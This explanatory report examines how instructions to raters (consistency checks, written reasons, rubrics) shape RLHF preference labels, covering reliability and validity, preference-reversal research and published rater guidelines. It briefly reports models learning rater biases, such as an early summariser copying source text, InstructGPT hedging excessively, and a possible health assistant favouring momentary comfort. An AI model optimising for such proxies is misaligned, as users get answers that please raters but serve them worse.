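# How instructions to be consistent, give reasons or follow a rubric change the preferences human raters report

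## Preference labels, instructions to raters, and what makes a label better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, chiefly language models, on people's judgements of their output. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. A second model, the reward model, is trained on many of these judgements to predict which answers people will favour. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method suits qualities that no program can check, such as the tone of a reply or the pace of a story. Developers also use such comparisons to test finished models against each other.

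This report uses "rater" for a person who compares answers, also called an annotator, labeller or crowdworker in the literature. A preference label is a rater's recorded verdict on a pair of answers, sometimes including how strong the preference is. Developers often tell raters to keep their verdicts consistent, write down their reasons or score answers against a list of criteria, and any of these instructions can change which answer wins. The change may make the label a better measurement of quality, or it may replace the rater's judgement with somebody else's rule. These effects are hard to tell apart because agreement between labels is the easiest thing to measure, and both effects can increase it.

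### How a rater makes one label

Most of this work is not public. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released one of these sets in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with over 40,000 comparisons and the guidelines their raters used.

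Under the guidelines, raters should weigh the overall impact of an answer's mistakes rather than count them. In one example, the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but says the final was on 13 July in Munich. The other gives the correct date and place, 14 July in Berlin, but names England as the winner. The first answer has two mistakes and the second has one, but the first ranks higher because the user wanted to know the winner.

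The rater then enters a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, and a separate code covers pairs in which neither answer is valid. A grade of 2 in either direction is for cases such as a misleading answer paired with a completely wrong one, so the football label would probably be −2.

A rater who counted errors would have put England first, and would have done the same on every similar pair. The verdict therefore depended on a rule as well as on the two answers. That rule looks right here, because few people would prefer the correct date and the wrong champion. For other pairs, no rule looks clearly right. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. One is regular and uplifting, and the other is looser and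 includes a joke about the fish's three-second memory. Telling raters how to weigh neat rhyme against surprise would largely determine which poem they chose.

Labels are also filtered and combined before the reward model is trained on them. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for each pair and kept the three that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three labels and rounded the result. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the published data but did not use them in training.

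### How a reward model learns from labels

The usual link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal reward scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. As Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change these chances, because the added constant cancels. A reward score therefore has meaning only in comparison with another.

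To build the reward model, a developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and its answer. The developer scores the chosen and rejected answers, uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, which training reduces. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large. Minimizing the loss over the whole dataset means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If raters choose one kind of answer over another 73 times in 100, the best-fitting score gap is about 1 point. The 27 dissenting choices narrow the gap, but the scores don't show whether those choices came from people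 with different tastes or from slips of attention.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, made the process widely known. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced between six pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

Developers commonly reduce the strength of a preference to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, as Anthropic did with the eight-point scale in its early work, so a weak preference can count as much as a strong one. The reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, format, length and taste into a single score. Lambert adds that the score also reflects how the framing of the comparison influenced the rater. If a guideline shifts verdicts in the same direction across thousands of pairs, the reward model cannot separate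 the guideline's effect from the raters' preferences.

### The three instructions

NVIDIA's guidelines happen to contain all three of the instructions at issue, which makes them a convenient source of sample wordings.

A consistency demand is an instruction, check or incentive for a rater's answers to agree with one another or with a fixed standard. NVIDIA's raters compared two answers and also gave each an overall helpfulness score from 1 to 5, which "should be consistent with preference ranking". Wang and colleagues specified that a "slightly better" verdict goes with a gap of at most one point between the scores, and a "much better" verdict with a gap of two or more. A rater who gives both answers a 4 but strongly prefers one therefore has to change either a score or the preference. Because the guidelines base the strength of the preference on the scores, the natural choice is to change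 the preference. Raters can also be asked to match their own earlier verdicts, their colleagues' verdicts or an answer key.

A rationale is the explanation a rater writes, or the evidence a rater marks, to support a verdict. NVIDIA's raters had to provide "a short explanation (typically 1-2 sentences / 10-50 words)" for each ranking. They could not use first-person or vague statements, and their opening sentence had to follow a set form naming the better answer. Raters can do this easily when the deciding point is an articulable feature, one they can readily name, such as a factual error or excessive length. They have more trouble when it is a tacit feature, one that sways them but is hard to describe. For example, someone who liked the second goldfish poem because it felt more alive would struggle to put that in an acceptable sentence.

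A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, by which raters score an output. NVIDIA's has five axes, each scored from 1 to 5: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. For the top mark in correctness, an answer must be "completely correct and accurate to what is requested by the prompt", with no necessary detail missing. The alternative to a rubric is a holistic judgement, a single overall verdict not built up from separate scores. NVIDIA's rubric mixes the two approaches, since the overall score may include considerations that the other axes miss. In comparative judgement, people pick the better of two items, with or without a rubric, and a statistical method combines many such picks into a ranking.

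*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, gave raters much lighter instructions. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, could call the two "about the same", and could add a note. The researchers stressed overall preference and avoided suggesting that a more personalised answer was better.

Comparing the labels from these two projects would not show the effect of the instructions, because the raters, prompts and answers also differ. NVIDIA's raters received their three instructions together, so the comparison could not separate the effect of each one. Isolating the effect of one instruction takes two groups of raters who judge the same pairs, one with the instruction and one without it.

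### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements agree. Validity is how far a judgement tracks what it is meant to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) uses the standard example of a bathroom scale. A scale that shows the same weight every time is reliable, but if it is always five pounds out, it is less valid than an accurate one. Tall people tend to weigh more, but weighing someone repeatedly to measure their height would only give a steadier estimate of their weight.

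Within-rater reliability is how often a person agrees with their own earlier verdicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for preferences that were originally strong and 58.6% for slight ones. The sample is small. For comparison, someone who had an 80% chance of choosing a particular answer each time, regardless of their earlier choice, would repeat their choice 68% of the time. Judgments of a single exchange can vary much more. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater may have had no preference, or only a constructed preference, which a person forms when asked.

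Between-rater reliability is how much different raters agree with each other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Raw percentages overstate reliability because some agreement happens by chance. For example, two people who ignore the question, each roll a die and answer "yes" only on a six will agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If InstructGPT's raters chose each side equally often, their kappa was about 0.45. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but they used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they computed it after dropping outlying labels and contested pairs. Because of these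 differences, comparing the two figures reveals little about whose raters were better.

Instructions can raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which presents a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports that unanimity among three raters on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75 as the instructions were revised over several pilot rounds. The new wording may have led raters to look at the right thing, or it may have given them a shared convention for doubtful cases. The first explanation seems more likely for questions of fact, but the rise in agreement is compatible with either.

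Unreliable labels cannot be very valid, because validity, expressed as a correlation, can never exceed the square root of reliability. But reliable labels can still measure the wrong thing, so James (2026) is only partly right to say in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that the consistency of human judgements "determines" the validity of datasets. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. All three could pass a consistency check by applying their own reading every time.

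It helps somewhat to look at both kinds of reliability together, as *Consistency is Key* (2023) does in a grid of stability over time against agreement between raters. Raters who are stable but disagree with each other probably hold different perspectives. Raters who are unstable and also disagree are probably facing an ambiguous or difficult item. Agreement without stability suggests systematic errors. When both are high, the paper infers that the item is straightforward and the labels are good. However, raters who have all learned the same mistaken rule would also be stable and agree with each other.

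### An illustration: agreement up, validity down

The numbers that follow are invented, to show that the two properties can move in opposite directions and by how much.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1. Free raters, who work without a rule, report true quality plus random noise, which also has a variance of 1 and is independent of other raters' noise. True quality accounts for half the variance in their scores, so the correlation between two raters' scores (their reliability) is 0.50. The correlation between one rater's scores and true quality (their validity) is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

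Now suppose the raters follow a rule and report a proxy for quality, such as how fully an answer covers a checklist. The proxy also has a variance of 1, and it correlates 0.6 with true quality. Because the rule is easy to apply, the noise variance falls to 0.1. Reliability rises to 1/1.1, or 0.91, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who measured only agreement. But validity falls to 0.6/√1.1, or 0.57.

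Averaging over n raters divides the noise variance by n, which widens the difference. The validity of the average is 1/√(1 + 1/n) for free raters and 0.6/√(1 + 0.1/n) for rule-followers. The last column below shows how closely a proxy would have to correlate with true quality for the rule to match free judgement.

| Raters averaged | Validity, free raters | Validity, rule-followers | Break-even correlation of the proxy |
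|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Averaging reduces independent noise but not errors that raters share. The rule therefore helps a single rater if the proxy correlates above 0.74 with true quality, which a decent checklist might manage, but it helps a panel of five only if the correlation exceeds 0.92. A rule that improves one rater's labels can make a panel's average worse. This may also apply to a reward model, which learns from tens of thousands of labels and so in some ways resembles a very large panel.

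The illustration favours free raters by assuming that they share no errors, but real raters do. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the known biases in preference data. Suppose that free raters also share a bias with a variance of 0.5, unrelated to quality. Their reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.60, another case where agreement increases without better labels, while the validity of a five-rater average drops from 0.91 to 0.77. The break-even for the rule also falls to 0.77. The case for a rubric or a consistency demand is therefore strongest where untrained raters share a known error that the instruction corrects, and weakest where their errors are independent and there are enough raters to average them out.

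Reidsma and Carletta found a similar effect in machine learning in a 2008 simulation, reported in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They created data with known true labels, corrupted the labels as human raters might, and trained a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network performed well even at low agreement, and its true accuracy was higher than its accuracy measured against the corrupted test labels. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test labels contained the same error. If the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, the usual mark of trustworthy data. The network sorted items into five categories and did not score preferences, but the same reasoning applies to any learner that looks for patterns.

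### Yardsticks for a better label

In the illustration true quality was a known number. In real studies it never is, and researchers use substitutes.

Asking raters to judge the same items again is the easiest way to check labels, since it requires no outside standard. But this check can miss that raters are judging the wrong quality, and raters may remember their first choices. An instruction to be consistent also directly targets agreement between repeat judgements, so it will almost certainly raise that agreement somewhat, whether or not the judgements get better.

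Expert opinion at least comes from outside the group. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a measure called cross-replication reliability, which compares one group's labels with another's and corrects for chance agreement. When one group is made up of experts, the result estimates validity. Dividing it by the square root of each group's own reliability gives a corrected score, which estimates how well the two groups' averages would match. Experts are fallible too, and some questions have no settled answer, such as whether a photograph of a Lego figure holding a Lego guitar contains a guitar. Circularity is a worse problem for studies of instructions, because the experts have often written the rubric or trained on it. If the experts in the illustration followed the same proxy as the rule-followers, the rule-followers would get a perfect corrected score of 1.0 and the free raters 0.6.

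An experimenter can also make one answer worse on purpose, by planting an error in it or by generating it without a constraint that the user asked for. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase. If a model answers the prompt with and without the constraint, the experimenter knows which answer is better before anyone reads them. This is the firmest standard of the four, but it covers only differences that an experimenter can name and create. It will tend to favour raters who have a list of specific things to look for, and a gain on planted errors is weak evidence of better labels on goldfish poems. The deliberately worsened answer may also be better in some way the experimenter didn't plan.

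Researchers can measure later satisfaction by asking people, days or weeks after a choice, whether they are pleased with what they chose. This measure comes closest to what a preference is for, at least with things people take home and live with. It is still a self-report, and people normally experience only the option they picked, so they cannot say how satisfied they would have been with the other. It also transfers badly to RLHF, because the rater is seldom the person who asked the question and never has to act on the answer. Even a real user's satisfaction depends on when researchers ask about it. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time.

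## Evidence that preferences are partly made when asked for

Most ways of checking a label assume that the rater had a preference before being asked. On that assumption, a good instruction helps the rater report the preference and a bad one gets in the way. Psychologists have doubted the assumption since around 1970. If the question helps produce the preference, then an instruction to be consistent, give reasons or follow a rubric also helps produce the answer, and there may be no earlier preference to check that answer against.

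### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students imagined they owned a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

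Someone with a settled view of the two bets should put the higher price on the one they chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) later put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Only 17% ever chose the riskier bet and then priced the safer one higher. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because the students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

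Carelessness doesn't explain the reversals either. Suppose a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and slips sometimes flip the choice or the order of the prices, at whatever rates fit best. Solving the equations for the students' answers gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, but slips would then produce the two kinds of reversal equally often. The two kinds actually made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

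Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people use the same information differently when they price bets and when they choose between them. A person who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually not far enough. A person who chooses can compare the bets feature by feature, and the odds count for more. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review, describes later support for this explanation. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two instead of money, as expected if naming a price in dollars draws attention to prizes in dollars.

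The gap between choosing and scoring also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic reports, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Because comparing and scoring can give different answers, NVIDIA's rule that a rater's preference must fit the helpfulness scores may determine which answer counts, as well as catching mistakes.

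In a third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play for real money, with careful instructions, three rounds of answers and reminders of what they had said before. Eleven still reversed at least some of the time. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have 150 fewer points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

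The experimenters then urged the 11 students to resolve their inconsistencies. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused. The revised answers were more consistent, but it is hard to say whether they were closer to what the students wanted. One student described choosing and pricing as "two different models" and said he wouldn't change them.

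### From reversals to constructed preferences

Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the view that people form preferences when asked for them. His review compares this view to a baseball umpire who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, unlike two others who say they call pitches as they see them or as they are. Slovic's claim is limited to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. It allows that people may already know they like coffee.

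Slovic's account of how people construct preferences draws partly on Payne, Bettman and Johnson, who described an "adaptive decision maker" whose strategy depends on the complexity of the task, the time available and the form the response must take. The person may judge by the most important quality alone, ignore features the options share, ignore small differences, or add a consideration that makes one option look clearly better. A rater with two long answers and little time might judge by accuracy alone, but might also notice style if the answers were short.

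In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse had already drawn the harsher conclusion that some people answering opinion polls held fixed opinions and most of the others answered more or less at random. He later called these random answers non-attitudes. Interviewers had put the same policy questions to the same Americans three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when coin tosses would give 10. On Converse's account, about 30% of people had an opinion and half of the other 70% repeated themselves by luck, which gives 13 in 20. The first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as the second interview did, which wouldn't happen if people were gradually changing their minds.

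A milder account, in which each person leans one way and gives their usual answer 77% of the time, fits those numbers too. About 13 people in 20 would then take the same side in any two interviews, and the first interview would predict the third as well as the second did. Converse's best evidence against this account is that answers were much steadier among people who had brought up the topic themselves. This is discouraging for data labelling, because raters seldom choose what they judge.

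### The rival view: discovered preferences

Slovic recounts that the economist Charles Plott set out with David Grether in 1979 to discredit the reversals as a problem for economics. They worked through 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including weak incentives and the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and said that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

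He gave a fuller answer in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), which introduced the discovered preference hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but don't fully know them at first and learn them through reflection and practice, so reversals are then beginners' mistakes. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, write that on this interpretation such anomalies are errors in stated preferences and leave standard theory intact.

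Some experiments support Plott. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But the penalties make the result hard to interpret, because a trader who loses money on every reversal may be learning what he likes or merely what the experimenter punishes. *Preference Discovery* makes a similar distinction between learning about objective circumstances and learning about oneself. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer found in 2009 that market experience removed some anomalies and created new ones, which fits poorly with the idea that experience uncovers an existing preference. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's hypothesis, although Sugden (2024) points out in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had once argued something similar.

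Feedback seems to matter more than repetition. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found in 2006 that repeating a gambling task reduced one well-known violation of standard theory only when people received feedback. RLHF raters repeat their task many times but seldom learn how an answer worked out for the person who asked. So even if Plott is right about experienced traders, raters may never get the kind of experience his hypothesis requires.

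### What the two views predict about instructions

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same answers under different rubrics. If raters discover preferences they already have, the groups' judgments should differ at first and converge with experience, because their underlying tastes are similar. A rubric would help by drawing attention to things that raters would eventually have cared about anyway. An instruction just to be consistent would mostly remove careless errors, and without feedback it might do little else.

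If preferences are constructed, the two groups could reach different verdicts and keep them. Each group could also become highly consistent, since people can build an orderly set of values on an arbitrary starting point. Where raters have no attitude, the instruction alone may determine their verdict.

A constructed preference can still be a good one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, proposed that surveys on the value of nature should break the question into parts and combine them by an explicit method. They compared the survey designer to an architect building a defensible value, rather than an archaeologist uncovering one that already exists. By the same reasoning, a rubric can be a respectable way to reach a verdict, but the developer should defend its design openly because the design shapes much of the verdict.

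### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two datasets of AI feedback. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful it would be to answer a prompt, both on a 100-point scale. The researchers searched for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same rater, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

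Both counts include differences that a good rater ought to show. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the raters were scoring different replies, which they are supposed to tell apart. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9%, from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. The finding that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to come from this larger pool, which presumably contains many more pairs of different replies.

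No rater in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Nearly half the raters scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers thought was the right direction, but these gaps are still included in the 240. Going by the figures in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected.

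The other three pairs are more informative because both prompts in each pair made the same request in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24% for two requests for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored at 100 and 0. The average score also fell from 79.6 for one wording of the reactor request to 64.7 for the other, so the wording seems to have shifted many raters' scores in the same direction. Still, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably think that ignoring alarms sounds worse than seeking more power.

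The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores that differed by at least 15 points. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the content gives no basis for a preference | 25 | A stock greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
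| Constructed preference: there are several reasonable ways to judge | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the rater probably misread or misunderstood | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections aren't good | 63, 85 |

The researchers sorted the cases by an overall judgement that considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference in that case. They classed all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and present this as some support for the categories. But they had used the type of content to choose the category, so the match partly follows from how they sorted the cases.

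The rater who scored the greeting may have had no preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or may have moved the slider carelessly or scored the greeting relative to the other replies on the screen. The researchers accept that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference would look the same to an observer. They also examined only inconsistent scores, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

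The Kanye West example is the most relevant to instructions. A rater could see the neutral reply as balanced and give it 87, or see it as evasive and give it 54. A guideline to reward balance would keep the score high, and one to penalise evasion would keep it low. Either would make the rater consistent, but neither would show which view the rater would have reached on their own. For unstable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend detailed rubrics and explicit weights, such as accuracy before fluency. That may well produce better data, but the developer would be choosing the weights.

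### More consistent raters were also stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on what is harmful. For this they used a measure that involves no repeated ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores

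A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than raters above it. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors push the average down instead of cancelling out.

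Another explanation seems at least as likely. Prompts on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 gets a very low ratio, while a more careful rater who scores a question about public records differently from a request for a stranger's address gets a higher one. The measure may therefore favour raters who apply one rule to a whole topic, and a rule such as "anything about privacy is dangerous" would also make them strict.

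The filtering result has the same weakness, since it uses the same measure. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't show how they calculated the percentage. They may have added the two counts, since 28 is about 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If so, removing inconsistent raters changed only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

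Even 11% is a lot for a safety dataset. But nobody had an independent measure of harm, so the flips don't show that the new verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A developer who selected raters this way would end up with a stricter safety standard, perhaps unintentionally. Selecting raters by background would not have the same effect, because age, income, politics and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio.

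### Objections to the reading

The simplest rival explanation is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and content of prompts. But they give no separate figures for those raters, and a person can pass a check and still rush through a greeting. Inattention probably explains more than the four cases, out of 44, that they assigned to measurement artefacts.

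They also consider the objection that better statistics would solve the problem. A developer could add a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula, or collect enough labels for errors to average out. They reply that one noise term can't distinguish a score that carries no information from one that is informative only under a particular wording, and that errors in a consistent direction don't average out. The second point is convincing, and the reactor prompts illustrate it. Non-attitudes are less of a problem for the objection. If they really are random, a reward model can tolerate quite a lot of them, as Reidsma and Carletta's simulation suggested.

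On cost, Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. They accept that human feedback may matter less as training comes to rely on answers a program can check, but say that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common the problem is across datasets or how much it affects finished models. They also accept that many comparisons involve clear differences in quality, on which raters probably do have stable preferences.

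Asking the same question again would still not identify raters who consistently misread the criterion. The researchers say identifying them requires other methods, such as interviews about how raters understand the task.

### The same comparisons three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s repeat test, ten raters repeated their earlier choice 68.0% of the time. This test was smaller but better controlled, because the pairs were identical and the raters couldn't see their earlier choices. They were also judging answers to their own questions, which should have made real preferences more likely. Strong preferences were steadier than slight ones, but in so small a sample the difference could easily be due to chance. Raters could also call two answers about the same, so some of the changes may have been to a tie.

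Leaving ties aside, the 68% rate of repeated choices fits both of the accounts that fitted Converse's polls. Raters might have had fixed preferences on 36% of the pairs and chosen at random on the rest, or they might have had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer on every pair. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish the accounts, because both predict that raters would make the same choice all three times on 52% of pairs. With a fourth round, the predictions would differ only slightly, at 44% for the first account and 41% for the second.

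The difference matters once raters are given an instruction. Suppose the instruction raises one answer's score by the same amount for every rater, enough to make a rater who was choosing at random pick that answer 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same increase would only bring a rater who had picked the other answer 80% of the time to an even split, and it wouldn't change the choice of a rater with a fixed preference. Two groups of raters with identical repeat rates could therefore respond quite differently to the same instruction.

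Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs, out of 821 usable judgements, where the rater had called one answer much better. This is a sensible way to get steadier labels, but a strong preference may still depend on how someone asks for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students felt just as strongly about the choices they contradicted an hour later.

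## What AI developers have told their raters

If raters partly form their preferences as they answer, both the wording of the question and the developer's response to an unwelcome answer matter. Some of the fullest public evidence on both dates from 2020 to 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published parts of their instructions to raters in the appendices of research papers. The three companies had quite different views of the rater's role.

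### Raters as stand-ins for the researchers

An early OpenAI project shows why developers began to manage raters closely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave a data-labelling company written instructions and about 100 comparisons that the researchers had made. The raters liked summaries that copied from the source text, and the model learned to copy heavily. The raters thought its summaries were good, though the researchers found them fairly poor.

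Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired raters because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves. They told raters to consider six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities nearer the top of the list counted for more, but there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. Raters were to learn how to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website".

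During paid training, the researchers gave raters feedback by showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. Raters could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room, in office hours or on video calls. So the raters largely learned to weight the six qualities as the researchers did, although nobody had written the weights down.

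Sometimes an instruction overrode a preference that raters probably had. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues told raters to care less about fluent sentences. The human-written summaries had started out as bullet points, so marking them down for choppy prose would have made the comparison unfair.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out details that others had missed, or just persuaded each other.

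Leaving out raters who agreed less often with their colleagues or the researchers did not improve the reward model, and leaving out labels that raters were less confident about made it worse. Using the most common verdict among three raters raised agreement with the researchers to 77%, from 72% for a single rater.

OpenAI used much the same approach for InstructGPT, on a far wider range of tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and that OpenAI told them what to do when these aims conflicted. In the final evaluations, they were usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could still prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and the stakes were not high, as they would be with medical advice or a loan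 application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

For the training data, however, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first. Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter to a neighbour, and one answer is a well-written letter while the other is a refusal. A rater who followed instructions would prefer the letter in training and the refusal in the final evaluation. A consistency check across the two tasks would make this rater look unreliable, even though only the instruction had changed.

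OpenAI screened raters for its training team by testing how well they agreed with its researchers, with soft cutoffs of 75% for ranking answers and for flagging sensitive content. It also hired raters who skipped the test. These unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The figures give no sign that screening made raters agree more with each other, though they don't show that it reduced agreement, because the two groups may have judged different answers.

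OpenAI stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful" after finding that they had to guess too much about how people would use the answer. Raters instead reported narrower things, such as sexual content, violent content or remarks that denigrate a protected group. These are easier to identify and probably easier to agree on, but an answer can contain none of them and still do harm.

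OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, which may be why InstructGPT tended to hedge too much. When a user asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed factors that might affect the result, although the pumpkin would probably explode. The researchers suspect that raters favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They had no experiment to confirm this, and they called for more study of how different instructions affect the data and the model.

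### Leaving more to the rater

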